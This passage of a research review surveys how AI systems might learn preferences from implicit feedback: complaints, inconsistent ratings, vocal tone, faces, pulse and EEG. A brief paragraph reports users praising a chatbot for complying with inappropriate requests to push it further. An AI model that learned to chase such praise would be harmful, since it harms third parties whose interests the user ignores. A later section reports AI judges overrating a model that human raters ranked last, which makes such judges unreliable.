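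A separate AI judge often missed the improvement when it compared the revisions without seeing the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out real cases in which only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Some of these apparent errors may come from unreliable labels for what counted as fixed, but even with planted faults, the judge chose correctly only 55% of the time for the larger model. Developers who rely on AI judges could therefore dismiss useful user feedback because the judge can't detect what it improved.

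This may help explain some earlier disappointing results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once from scratch. A reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, which is still no advantage over starting from scratch. Training on the rewritten answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more realistic ones.

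Complaints also need sorting before they are suitable for training. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, an AI model judged that only 48% of them applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Someone who requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has stated a personal condition, and a model trained on it would make every pasta recipe vegan. The condition is still useful for answering that user, and Gao and colleagues' written descriptions are one way to keep it. Feedback is also hard to find. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to pick it out of full conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained any.

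Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. They saw users praise a chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Such praise may accurately express what the user wants, but rewarding the praised answers could harm other people. Written feedback includes those people's interests only if the user chooses to mention them.

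### Ratings without a settled preference

When we infer preferences from what people do or say, we assume they have an opinion to express. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect one. They draw on decades of survey research on non-attitudes, which are answers people give without holding an opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

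In PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's two ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a stable rating, and another 32% to be preferences constructed on the spot. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer might seem either balanced or evasive.

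These percentages describe only ratings selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean 57% of all ratings are empty. People who score inconsistently may also still have stable preferences. The person who gave 10, 50 and 100 to a polite greeting might choose it over a rude one every time, and be unsure only about what the numbers mean.

The second data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to requests with the same meaning but different wording. About 71% of these pairs of ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, someone gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

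Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful. Those with below-average inconsistency gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Random error would be less worrying because it would tend to cancel out with more annotators.

The remaining annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who gives every request 100 without reading it is consistent by this measure, so part of the link between consistency and high ratings may come from the measure itself. Filtering could also remove thoughtful people who find hard cases difficult to rate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

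Extra signals could help distinguish some of these cases. Gaze data might show that an annotator skipped the line about the reactor, which would suggest carelessness, or read it several times, which would suggest real difficulty. Hesitation is less useful for detecting non-attitudes, because someone with no opinion about a greeting may click as quickly as someone who is sure.

Developers can learn about preferences more cheaply by offering a "no opinion" button and showing annotators their own conflicting ratings. For the reactor requests, they could show both versions on one screen and ask whether the difference was intentional. For the answer about Kanye West, they could ask for a reason each time. The annotator might explain that the answer seemed fair at first and evasive later, which a recording of their eyes or pulse couldn't reveal.

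## Tone of voice and facial reactions

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, pace and pausing with which someone says words. A transcript omits it, along with sighs, laughs and hoarseness. If a user tells a voice assistant "great, that's really helpful", the transcript is the same whether she is grateful or sarcastic, so a developer who trains a model on it may count a complaint as praise. A camera might have recorded her rolling her eyes. Researchers have tried to learn from both voices and faces, and so far the evidence that this works is stronger for voices.

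### The same words in different voices

Researchers can isolate what a transcript leaves out by keeping the words fixed and changing only the delivery. *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,137 short messages to a voice assistant. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and three of the researchers kept only those whose words revealed nothing about how the speaker sounded. The team then produced most messages in three versions: a target voice (sobbing, for example), an alternative voice (laughter) and a neutral one. The targets cover 39 attributes: 23 of the speaker or voice, such as age, anger, whispering or a cough, and 16 background sounds, such as rain or an alarm.

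A system that works only from the transcript has no basis for answering the three versions differently. If a system's answers suit each version, it must have used the sound.

The tests covered 12 speech models from 2024 and 2025 that take audio as input without a separate transcript. The models had to transcribe each message, answer multiple-choice questions about the voice, answer harder questions that combined voice and words, and reply as they would in a conversation. GPT-4o-Audio did best overall. Its transcripts were about 98% similar in meaning to the originals, but it answered only 66% of the questions about the voice correctly. The other models scored between 25% and 65% on those questions. Newer models may do better.

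### Detecting a tone and answering it well

Suppose a user with a hoarse voice asks for help preparing tomorrow's lecture. The assistant has to detect the hoarseness and then decide how to respond. It might suggest a shorter talk, or say nothing because the user only wants the slides finished. Some cues are ambiguous even when the assistant detects them. A shout, for example, is better evidence of arousal than of whether the feeling is pleasant, since people shout in joy as well as in anger.

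Zhou and colleagues separated the two steps by giving three of the models a written description of the vocal cue along with the audio. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Model | Reply fits the conversation | Reply takes the vocal cue into account | Same, with the cue described in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 4.37 | 3.42 | 4.45 |
| Step-Audio | 4.12 | 3.09 | 4.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.86 | 2.92 | 3.68 |

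The last column would be close to 5 if the models' only difficulty were detecting the cue. A written description of the cue closed about two thirds of GPT-4o-Audio's gap to a perfect score, so most of its difficulty seems to be in detection. The description closed only about a third of the gap for Qwen2.5-Omni, which suggests that this model often fails to respond well to a cue even when it is given in writing. These estimates only roughly separate detecting a cue from responding to it, because a written description also indicates that the cue matters.

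Three people also rated some of the replies, and they disagreed with the AI judges about GPT-4o-Audio. For naturalness, GPT-4o gave GPT-4o-Audio's replies 4.74, while people gave them 3.73. Gemini judged how well the spoken replies matched the user's vocal style and emotional state, and gave them 3.34, while people gave them 2.49. The human raters found the replies too long and formal, and the voice less warm than the others. Averaged over all six criteria, GPT-4o-Audio ranked first of the three models on the AI scores but last on the human scores. Three raters are too few to settle the ranking, but a developer who relied on the AI judges could easily have released the model these raters liked least.

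Most of the EchoMind audio is synthetic. Two voice actors recorded 491 of the messages, and the three best models did worse on these recordings than on synthetic versions of the same messages, especially in conversation. The models may do even worse with ordinary users, who aren't acting out their feelings.

### Training a model to respond to tone

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model to respond better to a speaker's voice. Each of their test messages comes in contrasting versions. For example, a user says "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", once happily and once angrily. A good reply shares the excitement in the first case and asks about the user's concerns in the second. For other messages, the versions differ in the speaker's age or gender, or in whether a compliment is sincere or sarcastic.

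Reinforcement learning needs a scorer. The researchers tried using OpenAI's gpt-audio, which took in both audio clips and rated the reply, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human experts, and 0.54 for sarcasm. Its written reasoning showed that it often inferred the speaker's mood from the words rather than the voice.

They therefore divided the job among several models. A set of small models labels the emotion, sarcasm, age and gender in the user's voice. The researchers trained these on the same sentences spoken in different styles, so the models couldn't predict the label from the words. Another model describes the tone of the reply. A text-only language model then reads both transcripts, the labels and the description, and gives a score from 1 to 5. This raised the correlation to 0.72 overall and 0.70 for sarcasm. When the researchers supplied the correct labels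 for the user's voice, the overall correlation was 0.78.

A text model can therefore judge tone fairly well once a person or program has described it in writing. Words can describe tone, but ordinary transcripts don't record it.

Training had three steps. First, an open model called Kimi-Audio learned to imitate demonstrations, because the original version answered contrasting messages in much the same way and so produced few good replies to reward. Second, this model generated 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 messages, the scorer rated them, and a faster reward model learned to reproduce the ratings. Third, the speech model wrote eight replies to each new message, and training made each reply more or less likely according to

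(score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the eight replies score 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The two best replies get +1.41, the two worst get −1.41, and the rest get zero. This step needed no human labels. The model scored higher with 20 hours of demonstrations plus reinforcement learning than with 100 hours of demonstrations alone.

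The ratings from people are more informative than the benchmark scores because the training and the benchmark used versions of the same automatic scorer. Ten people who knew little about the project rated from 1 to 5 how naturally each reply followed from the user's clip. The table includes a pipeline that transcribes the message and answers from the transcript alone, and a similar pipeline that also receives the correct label for the user's tone.

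| System | Emotion | Sarcasm | Acted dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 3.04 | 3.11 | 3.58 |
| GPT-4o voice mode | 3.83 | 3.08 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.95 | 3.13 | 3.65 |
| Kimi-Audio, original | 2.38 | 2.91 | 2.25 |
| Kimi-Audio, after demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.13 | 3.81 |
| Kimi-Audio, after reinforcement learning | 4.51 | 4.42 | 4.10 |
| Transcript plus correct tone label | 4.89 | 4.81 | 4.92 |

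People clearly preferred how the trained model handled tone. No one has shown as much for response times. But Yang and colleagues didn't train a second copy of Kimi-Audio the same way without information about tone, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The original Kimi-Audio did worse than the transcript-only pipeline and had a lot of room to improve.

### When the transcript is nearly enough

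A system that ignores tone scores about 3, because when two versions of a message call for opposite replies, the same reply often earns a 5 for one and a 1 for the other. On sarcasm, the transcript-only pipeline scored about 3. GPT-4o voice mode and Qwen2.5-Omni had the audio but also scored about 3, so it evidently made no difference. On emotion, these two models beat the transcript-only pipeline by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

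The last column of the table averages results on two collections of acted dialogue, one of them taken from the television series *Friends*. The researchers didn't select these lines for neutral wording, and here the transcript-only pipeline came within 0.2 points of GPT-4o voice mode. A furious person usually says something furious. Even so, adding the correct tone label raised the score from 3.58 to 4.92, so the words were far from enough for an ideal reply. (Part of that difference may come from how the reply sounded, since the label also guided the voice that delivered it.)

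Sarcasm is the hardest case for text partly because of how the researchers designed the test. They asked a language model for messages that read as entirely positive and contain none of the usual written signs of sarcasm, and each test includes only one message. In a real conversation, the transcript would include the three wrong answers that came before "you've outdone yourself", and a good text model might well work out that the user wasn't pleased. A fair comparison would give the text model that history. The sarcasm scores therefore don't measure how often transcripts fail in ordinary use.

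These messages are nonetheless the closest in either benchmark to feedback on an AI system. Most of the others test whether a system adapts to the tone of a request. A sarcastic compliment is a criticism of the previous answer, and a system that misses the tone will mistake it for praise. Even a crude sarcasm detector could prevent some of these errors when a developer searches voice conversations for complaints.

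### A perceived feeling is not a preference

Affective computing, which builds systems to recognise and respond to feelings, usually measures success by agreement with labels, but it is easy to forget what those labels record. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that research on facial expressions has confused three questions: which expressions people produce, how accurately others infer the feeling behind them, and how others respond to an expression's appearance, whatever the person feels.

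Voice labels can also be mistaken for a record of what the speaker felt. For acted dialogue, the labels record what annotators perceived in a performance. For a synthetic voice, the label is the style the researchers requested, and no speaker felt anything. A model that predicts either kind of label perfectly may still be wrong about how a real user feels.

It may also be wrong about what the user wants. ParaS2S gives its judge a scoring guide under which the assistant should be sad and empathic when the user is sad, but some sad users only want practical information, such as train times. The guide also favours suggestions that match the speaker's apparent gender. In one sample exchange, the assistant suggests tank tops and shorts to a man who asks for gym clothes, and sports bras and leggings to a woman who asks in the same words. She might find this helpful or presumptuous, but no speaker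 was asked. EchoMind has a similar problem. Its measure of vocal empathy rewards replies that mirror the user's vocal style, but an angry caller may not want the assistant to sound angry.

The ParaS2S raters were ordinary listeners, who tended to give higher scores than the trained experts. In the listeners' ratings, reinforcement learning improved on demonstrations by about 8%, compared with 11% on the automatic benchmark. Yang and colleagues suggest that typical users may tolerate a tone-deaf reply more readily than the benchmark implies. If so, strength of preference matters here too, because people may notice that a reply has the wrong tone without caring much.

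### Learning rewards from faces

Researchers can avoid this problem by designing an experiment in which they already know what the person wants. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* by tying people's pay to the performance of a simulated taxi. Seventeen people sat in an isolated room and watched the taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Earlier researchers had asked people to teach with facial expressions, but these viewers knew only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

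Before training a network, six of the researchers tested whether people could do the job. Each watched a recording of every viewer's face next to a disguised version of the game, in which coloured masks hid what the objects were. They then ranked the three objects from best to worst. The measure was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. With three objects there are three pairs to put in order, and

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

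A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. The six researchers averaged 0.209, meaning they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That average was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Individual scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the best was significantly above chance.

Cui and colleagues infer from that one person's success that the faces contained enough information, which is reasonable because the result held up after a correction for having tested six people. But most people, including experts who had designed the game, could read very little from a stranger's face, even with money at stake and nothing else in the room to react to.

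The network's input was a series of measurements of facial movement and head motion from before and after each event, because people react late and sometimes in anticipation. Using only these measurements and no data from the game, it estimated the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.

The system ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.002) on held-out recordings from the same 17 people whose other recordings had trained it. The researchers then tested it live with 10 new viewers, while the taxi adjusted its behaviour to their reactions. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one that moved at random. In seven, the system ultimately gave the highest probability to a ranking that leads to the best possible driving.

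They also applied a version of the network to a robot arm sorting rubbish, using reactions from 14 of the original viewers. When they averaged everyone's reactions, the network's ranking of eight arm movements correlated with the correct ranking (τ = 0.70).

A network can evidently learn something from faces, but it is unclear how much this adds, because the experiments compared it only with random behaviour and not with feedback from a button. A viewer who pressed a key whenever the taxi hit a car would have given nearly perfect information. The researchers expect reactions to be less informative than deliberate feedback over the same period, but reactions take no extra work from viewers.

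### Do facial movements reveal emotions?

Many commercial systems assume that a smile means happiness and a scowl means anger. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that this assumption doesn't hold well enough for anyone to read an emotion from a face.

They set four criteria for inferring emotion from a face. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people rarely scowl when they aren't angry. The link generalises if both patterns hold across situations and cultures. The inference is valid if there is independent evidence that the person was angry.

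Reliability alone is not enough because a system has to reason backwards, from the scowl to the anger:

P(anger given scowl) = P(scowl given anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time, and scowls in 20% of angry moments and 5% of others, perhaps when concentrating. Scowls are four times as common when the person is angry, but angry scowls occur in 2% of all moments and other scowls in 4.5%. The probability that a scowl means anger is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.045), or about 31%.

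The 20% is realistic. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes. The 5% is invented, because few researchers report how often a face appears without the emotion. In one study of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 smiled in the way that supposedly shows genuine happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. The smile seemed to depend more on that interaction than on how happy the winner was.

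Validity is even harder to establish, because researchers have no direct measure of anger to compare facial expressions with. They have to rely on what people say they feel, what observers think those people feel, or what researchers assume an insult makes people feel.

Later work supports much of this. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity.

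Facial reactions seem to predict a group's average feeling better than one person's. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports on people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling about it very accurately, but individuals varied a great deal. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures, although many expressions were more subtle in Japan. A film studio that shows a trailer to a thousand people can therefore learn more from faces than a chatbot company can, since each chatbot answer usually has one reader.

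### Skipping the emotion

EMPATHIC partly answers the critique, because its network doesn't classify emotions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. But the network only has to learn which movements tend to accompany a crash in this game, so if people smile wryly at crashes, a wry smile counts as evidence of a crash.

This deals with validity, since the researchers know what each event was worth to the viewer. The other three criteria still apply, with "crash" in place of "anger". People have to react to most crashes, react differently to other things, and do both in new places. New viewers also have to react roughly as the earlier ones did.

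Research on robot errors tests this directly, because researchers can identify an error without asking anyone how they felt, and people tend to react when a robot drops something.

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. They recorded 49 people in 39 interactions. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned (such as brewing without a cup in place), and people reacted to 42 of the 43.

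The reactions were therefore reliable, although the coders knew when each error happened and were looking for a reaction. The results for specificity were more mixed.

| Signal | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions in which it appeared outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
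| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the initial reaction to an error lasted about 9 seconds on average, while an interaction lasted over 5 minutes, which left much more time for a smile. People may well have smiled more per minute during errors. Still, a system that treated every smile as a reaction to an error would raise many false alarms, because people also smiled at the robot's successes, at each other, at passers-by and at their phones. Grimaces and shocked expressions were much more specific to errors, but each appeared in fewer than a quarter of them.

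Timing is another difficulty. People took almost 19 seconds on average to react after an error became visible, and the delay varied widely. By then the robot may be performing a later step correctly. Returning customers also reacted when a step that had failed before went well, saying, for example, "oh it worked this time". A detector trained on surprise could mistake that reaction for a sign of another error.

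People also recorded the robot on their phones in 44% of interactions and used their phones for other things in 38%. A raised phone often hid the person's face. Participants in laboratory studies can seldom use their phones.

The most informative reactions were often spoken. About two thirds of the sentences about errors gave more information than that something was wrong, such as a guess that the robot hadn't pressed hard enough to pierce the coffee pod. People in groups volunteered such information for 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people on their own. Groups also produced more irrelevant talk, about four sentences a minute compared with one every ten minutes for people on their own. Most of what text-only feedback misses here is unrecorded speech, and a microphone and a good transcript would capture most of the useful remarks. However, many remarks relied on pointing or on words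 like "that", which make sense only with the video.

### New people and a question

Stiber and colleagues didn't train a detector on the hallway recordings. Other researchers have trained detectors, all in more controlled settings, and they generally report the best results for people whose reactions were in the training data.

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) had 30 people wear a neckband with two infrared cameras while they watched videos of humans and robots, most of which ended in a mishap. The neckband films the chin and cheeks from below, so it keeps working when the wearer turns away. Each wearer first spent about five minutes copying facial movements so that the researchers could tune the face-tracking model to that person. Their error detector did better than detectors that used an ordinary camera, and it generalised especially well to new data from the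 same people.

*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success at recognising repeated errors across different interactions with the same individual. The researchers acknowledge that they did not evaluate the models on entirely new people. A model can do well in such a test by learning that one participant purses her lips and another laughs, but this doesn't help it interpret a third person's reactions. Calibrating a model to each person may be fine for a factory worker who uses one robot every day, but it wouldn't suit a robot that meets strangers in a hallway.

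In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) found a practical way for a robot to respond to people it doesn't know, which is to ask them whether something is wrong. Their 28 participants assembled a bench and packed boxes with a robot arm in a laboratory. For half of them, the robot waited for the participant to report an error. For the other half, it also monitored faces and speech, using a face model trained on an earlier data set. If it detected a possible reaction while moving or just afterwards, it paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?"

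| Result | Waits for reports | Also monitors reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, assembly | 100% | 100% |
| Errors detected, packing | 91.7% | 100% |
| Average delay, assembly | 11.2 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Average delay, packing | 6.7 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Satisfaction with error handling, assembly (1–7) | 5 | 6.25 |

Reactions triggered 38.5% of the monitoring robot's detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing, and most of these reactions were facial. The face model had no training data from any packing task, so it transferred to some extent. But the researchers don't report how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong. Its question corrected the detector's mistakes, so a detector with many false alarms could still achieve 100%. Participants apparently didn't mind the unnecessary questions, and some took them as a sign that the robot was paying attention.

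The questions may also explain much of the speed. In packing, participants who worked with the monitoring robot reported errors themselves after 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds for those whose robot never asked. Detecting errors from reactions took 5.4 seconds, which was no faster than the first group's own reports. People seem to speak up sooner when they work with a robot that asks questions. A robot that asked at random moments, without a camera, might have had a similar effect, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

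Monitoring probably did help with people who would otherwise have kept quiet. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to report it until the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. Like the diner who tells the waiter that the meal was fine, they had an opinion they could easily have put into words. The robot only had to tell from their reactions when to ask, which is much easier than working out what the opinion was.

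A chatbot could do the same where the law allows it to monitor a user's face or voice. If a user sighs after the second paragraph, it could ask whether the answer is what she needed and keep her reply as feedback. None of these researchers tried this with chatbot answers, and faces may be less useful there because someone reading alone has no audience. In the hallway, everyone in a group reacted to the robot's errors, but not everyone who was alone did.

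## Discomfort measured in the body and brain

Someone reading an answer alone may keep a straight face while their heart races. Bodily signals don't depend on an audience, people can't easily fake them, and smartwatches already record some of them. They could be useful as feedback when faces and voices reveal little. But a racing heart accompanies several feelings, and only some of them are a reason to change the answer.

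Discomfort is an unpleasant feeling that a person would rather be without. It can be physical, as in a stuffy room, or social, as when a stranger stands too close. Fear is a response to a threat, so a stuffy room can cause discomfort without fear. Effort is the work of doing something hard, which people often enjoy. Excitement is pleasant, high arousal (activation). Disapproval is a judgement that something is wrong, and people can make it without feeling much. These states differ in arousal and valence (pleasantness).

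| State | Arousal | Valence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | Low to high | Unpleasant | A chatbot jokes about a reader's weight |
| Fear | High | Unpleasant | A reader learns that a symptom may be serious |
| Effort | Raised | Either | A student works through a difficult proof |
| Excitement | High | Pleasant | A reader finds out that she qualifies for a grant |
| Disapproval | Often low | Neutral or unpleasant | An editor notices a wrong date and corrects it |

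### What a raised pulse can mean

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) describes how the body prepares for danger. The heart beats faster and more regularly, the sweat glands open, and blood moves from the hands and feet to the vital organs and working muscles. The sympathetic nervous system controls this "fight or flight" response, largely without conscious thought. Three common measurements detect parts of the response, while electroencephalography (EEG) measures brain activity.

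| Signal | What the sensor measures | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Heartbeats per minute | Exercise, coffee, standing up |
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current passes through the skin, which sweat increases | Heat, surprise, mental effort |
| Pulse volume | How much the amount of blood in a finger changes with each beat | Cold hands, movement |
| EEG | Small voltages on the scalp from the combined activity of many brain cells | Blinking, jaw and neck muscles |

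Suppose a woman's watch shows her pulse rising from 70 to 95 beats per minute as she reads a chatbot's answer. She may have learned that she is seriously ill or that she has won a scholarship, or she may have been climbing stairs as she read. A more accurate watch wouldn't show whether her feelings were good or bad (their valence), because pulse mainly tracks arousal. Adding skin conductance and pulse volume doesn't help much, since both reflect the same nervous system and respond to good news as well as bad.

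EEG might do better, because some brain activity is related to how people evaluate what they see. But a program can interpret that activity only after learning from examples that someone has labeled. With any of these signals, the evidence about whether a feeling is pleasant has to come from the situation or the person.

### Two early designs

*Adapting Robot Behavior for Human–Robot Interaction* (Mitsunaga et al., 2008) describes an early attempt to use discomfort as feedback, made with a humanoid robot in Japan. The robot tracked how much people moved and how long they looked at its face, and treated both as signs of discomfort. It tried small changes in how close it stood, how often it met people's gaze, and how quickly it moved, then kept the changes that reduced those signs. A pilot with 12 people suggested that the robot could adapt to individual preferences.

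These behavioural signals are as ambiguous as a pulse. Someone may shift their feet because the robot is too close or because they have been standing for ten minutes, and a visitor may stare at its face out of fascination. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) point out that natural social signals require no extra effort from people but don't change suddenly, so a robot may need a long time to learn which of its actions caused a change.

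McDuff and Kapoor had four people each steer a simulated car around a maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. Pulse volume shrinks under stress, so the researchers scaled it from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest). In one recording, pulse volume began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. A reward based on pulse could therefore give a learning system an earlier sign of danger than a penalty for crashing.

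They then trained a network to predict pulse volume from the driver's view of the maze. After that, no driver was necessary. A car that learned by trial and error received the reward

λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse volume

where λ is the weight on the task, such as keeping up speed. Suppose λ is 0.25. Driving fast beside a wall might have a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse volume of 0.2, for a total of 0.35. Driving more slowly in the open, with values of 0.5 and 0.7, would give 0.65, so the car would learn to slow down and keep clear of the wall.

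The researchers tested three tasks: keeping up speed, travelling far from the start, and reaching a goal. In each, a mixture of the two rewards led to faster learning than either one alone, and weights around 0.25 worked best. A car trained mostly on predicted pulse stayed safe by hardly moving. When the weight on pulse started at 100% and fell with each attempt, the car quickly learned not to crash.

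It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the drivers' pulse data. McDuff and Kapoor compared their network's predictions only with random guesses. For the driver whose model they used in the main experiments, the network's typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for guessing. If the guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. The network gave low values to views of walls and tight turns, and its predictions helped the car more than a simple reward for distance from the nearest wall, but it may have learned more about the maze than about the driver's body.

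The maze also made the pulse unusually easy to interpret. Drivers had little to enjoy there, so a stressed driver was probably near a wall. People talk to chatbots about holidays, debts and diseases, so their arousal could have many different causes.

### Comfort learned from a wearable

Room temperature is a simpler case because people can readily say what they want. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) used an existing data set in which 14 people wore sensors during everyday life. The sensors measured heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and the temperature near the body. From time to time, people also reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither, which heart rate does not show.

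The researchers trained a separate model for each person and tested it on that person's later reports. Accuracy averaged about 70% and ranged from 39% to 93% across people. But the model with 93% accuracy had a Cohen's kappa of zero, meaning that it agreed with the person's reports no better than chance. A model that always gives the same answer would get these scores for someone who nearly always wants the same thing. Adding weather data made no statistically significant difference.

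Ihianle and colleagues then trained controllers to recommend temperature changes. The reward was the predicted probability that the person would want no further change, minus penalties for large or frequent adjustments. The data set contained no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so the researchers had to simulate the effect of each adjustment. They also used the same comfort model to train the controllers and to score their success. One controller recommended no change about 98% of the time and matched 69% of people's reports, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly below zero.

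Nobody felt any of these adjustments, so the results don't show that the controllers would make people more comfortable. A fair test would put people in a real room and compare the controllers with a thermostat the occupants can adjust themselves. The controllers would be most useful for people who can't easily adjust a thermostat, such as a sleeping person or a patient who can't speak.

### The brain's response to a mistake

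Sweat and pulse rise for many reasons, but a brain signal called the error-related potential is more specific. It is a characteristic change in voltage that EEG shows within a fraction of a second when people notice a mistake, their own or someone else's. It appears without any decision to respond, so a robot could use it to detect that a person has noticed a mistake without the person having to press a button.

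Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned error-related potentials into a reward. They used EEG recordings from an older experiment in which 12 people watched a robot that sometimes did something unexpected. A decoder learned to estimate the probability that a two-second stretch of EEG contained an error-related potential. For each person, the researchers trained the decoder only on data from the other 11. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but only slightly better than chance for a few people.

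The brain-based reward was 1 − p, where p was the probability that a stretch of EEG contained an error signal, so a 90% probability gave a reward of 0.1. The researchers added this to the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. By the last third of training, the arm with the brain-based reward succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with only the ordinary rewards never succeeded, while one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54%.

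A fairly inaccurate decoder can be enough to train the arm because random errors average out. Suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time, and gives a reward of 1 when it judges a move to be good and 0 when it judges it to be bad. Good moves will then earn 0.8 on average and bad moves 0.2. Any single reward may be wrong, but over thousands of moves the difference is clear. Systematic errors don't average out. If people's brains respond to an unexpected clever move as they do to a bad one, the arm will learn to avoid clever moves.

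The bigger problem is that none of the 12 people saw this arm. Their EEG came from sessions with another robot, and Kim and colleagues replayed it during the simulation. The reward is informative only if they matched error signals to the arm's bad moves, and they don't explain how. If a program first labelled the bad moves, the experiment tests how well the arm learns from a noisy version of those labels. If they replayed the recordings without matching them, the reward was unrelated to the arm's behaviour and the gain needs another explanation. Repeating the experiment with shuffled recordings would help to settle this.

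*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up using the same recordings, varied the weight on the brain signal. It used 0.5 − p as the reward, so the signal added nothing when the decoder's output p was 0.5.

| Weight on brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
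| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

With the heaviest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate, like the car that stayed safe by hardly moving. The researchers suggest that heavy feedback made the arm overcautious, which is plausible, but collisions varied so much between attempts that the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. In the earlier experiment, the heaviest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best. The task and the reward formula were different, so a developer can't assume that a weight that is safe in one system will be safe in another.

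Other researchers use near-infrared light to measure blood flow in the brain, a signal that responds more slowly than EEG. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2026) describes such recordings from 25 people who watched AI agents perform tasks. Decoders distinguished two levels of agent performance with an F1 score of 67% and three levels with 46% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). The researchers left training agents on these signals for later work.

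### Brain signals as feedback on text and images

Error-related potentials may not be enough for judging text, because a reader may dislike a paragraph without noticing any particular mistake. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) tried to infer preferences from EEG during ordinary reading. They used recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and judging each as positive, negative or neutral. Eye tracking showed which word a person was looking at, so the researchers could match the EEG to individual words.

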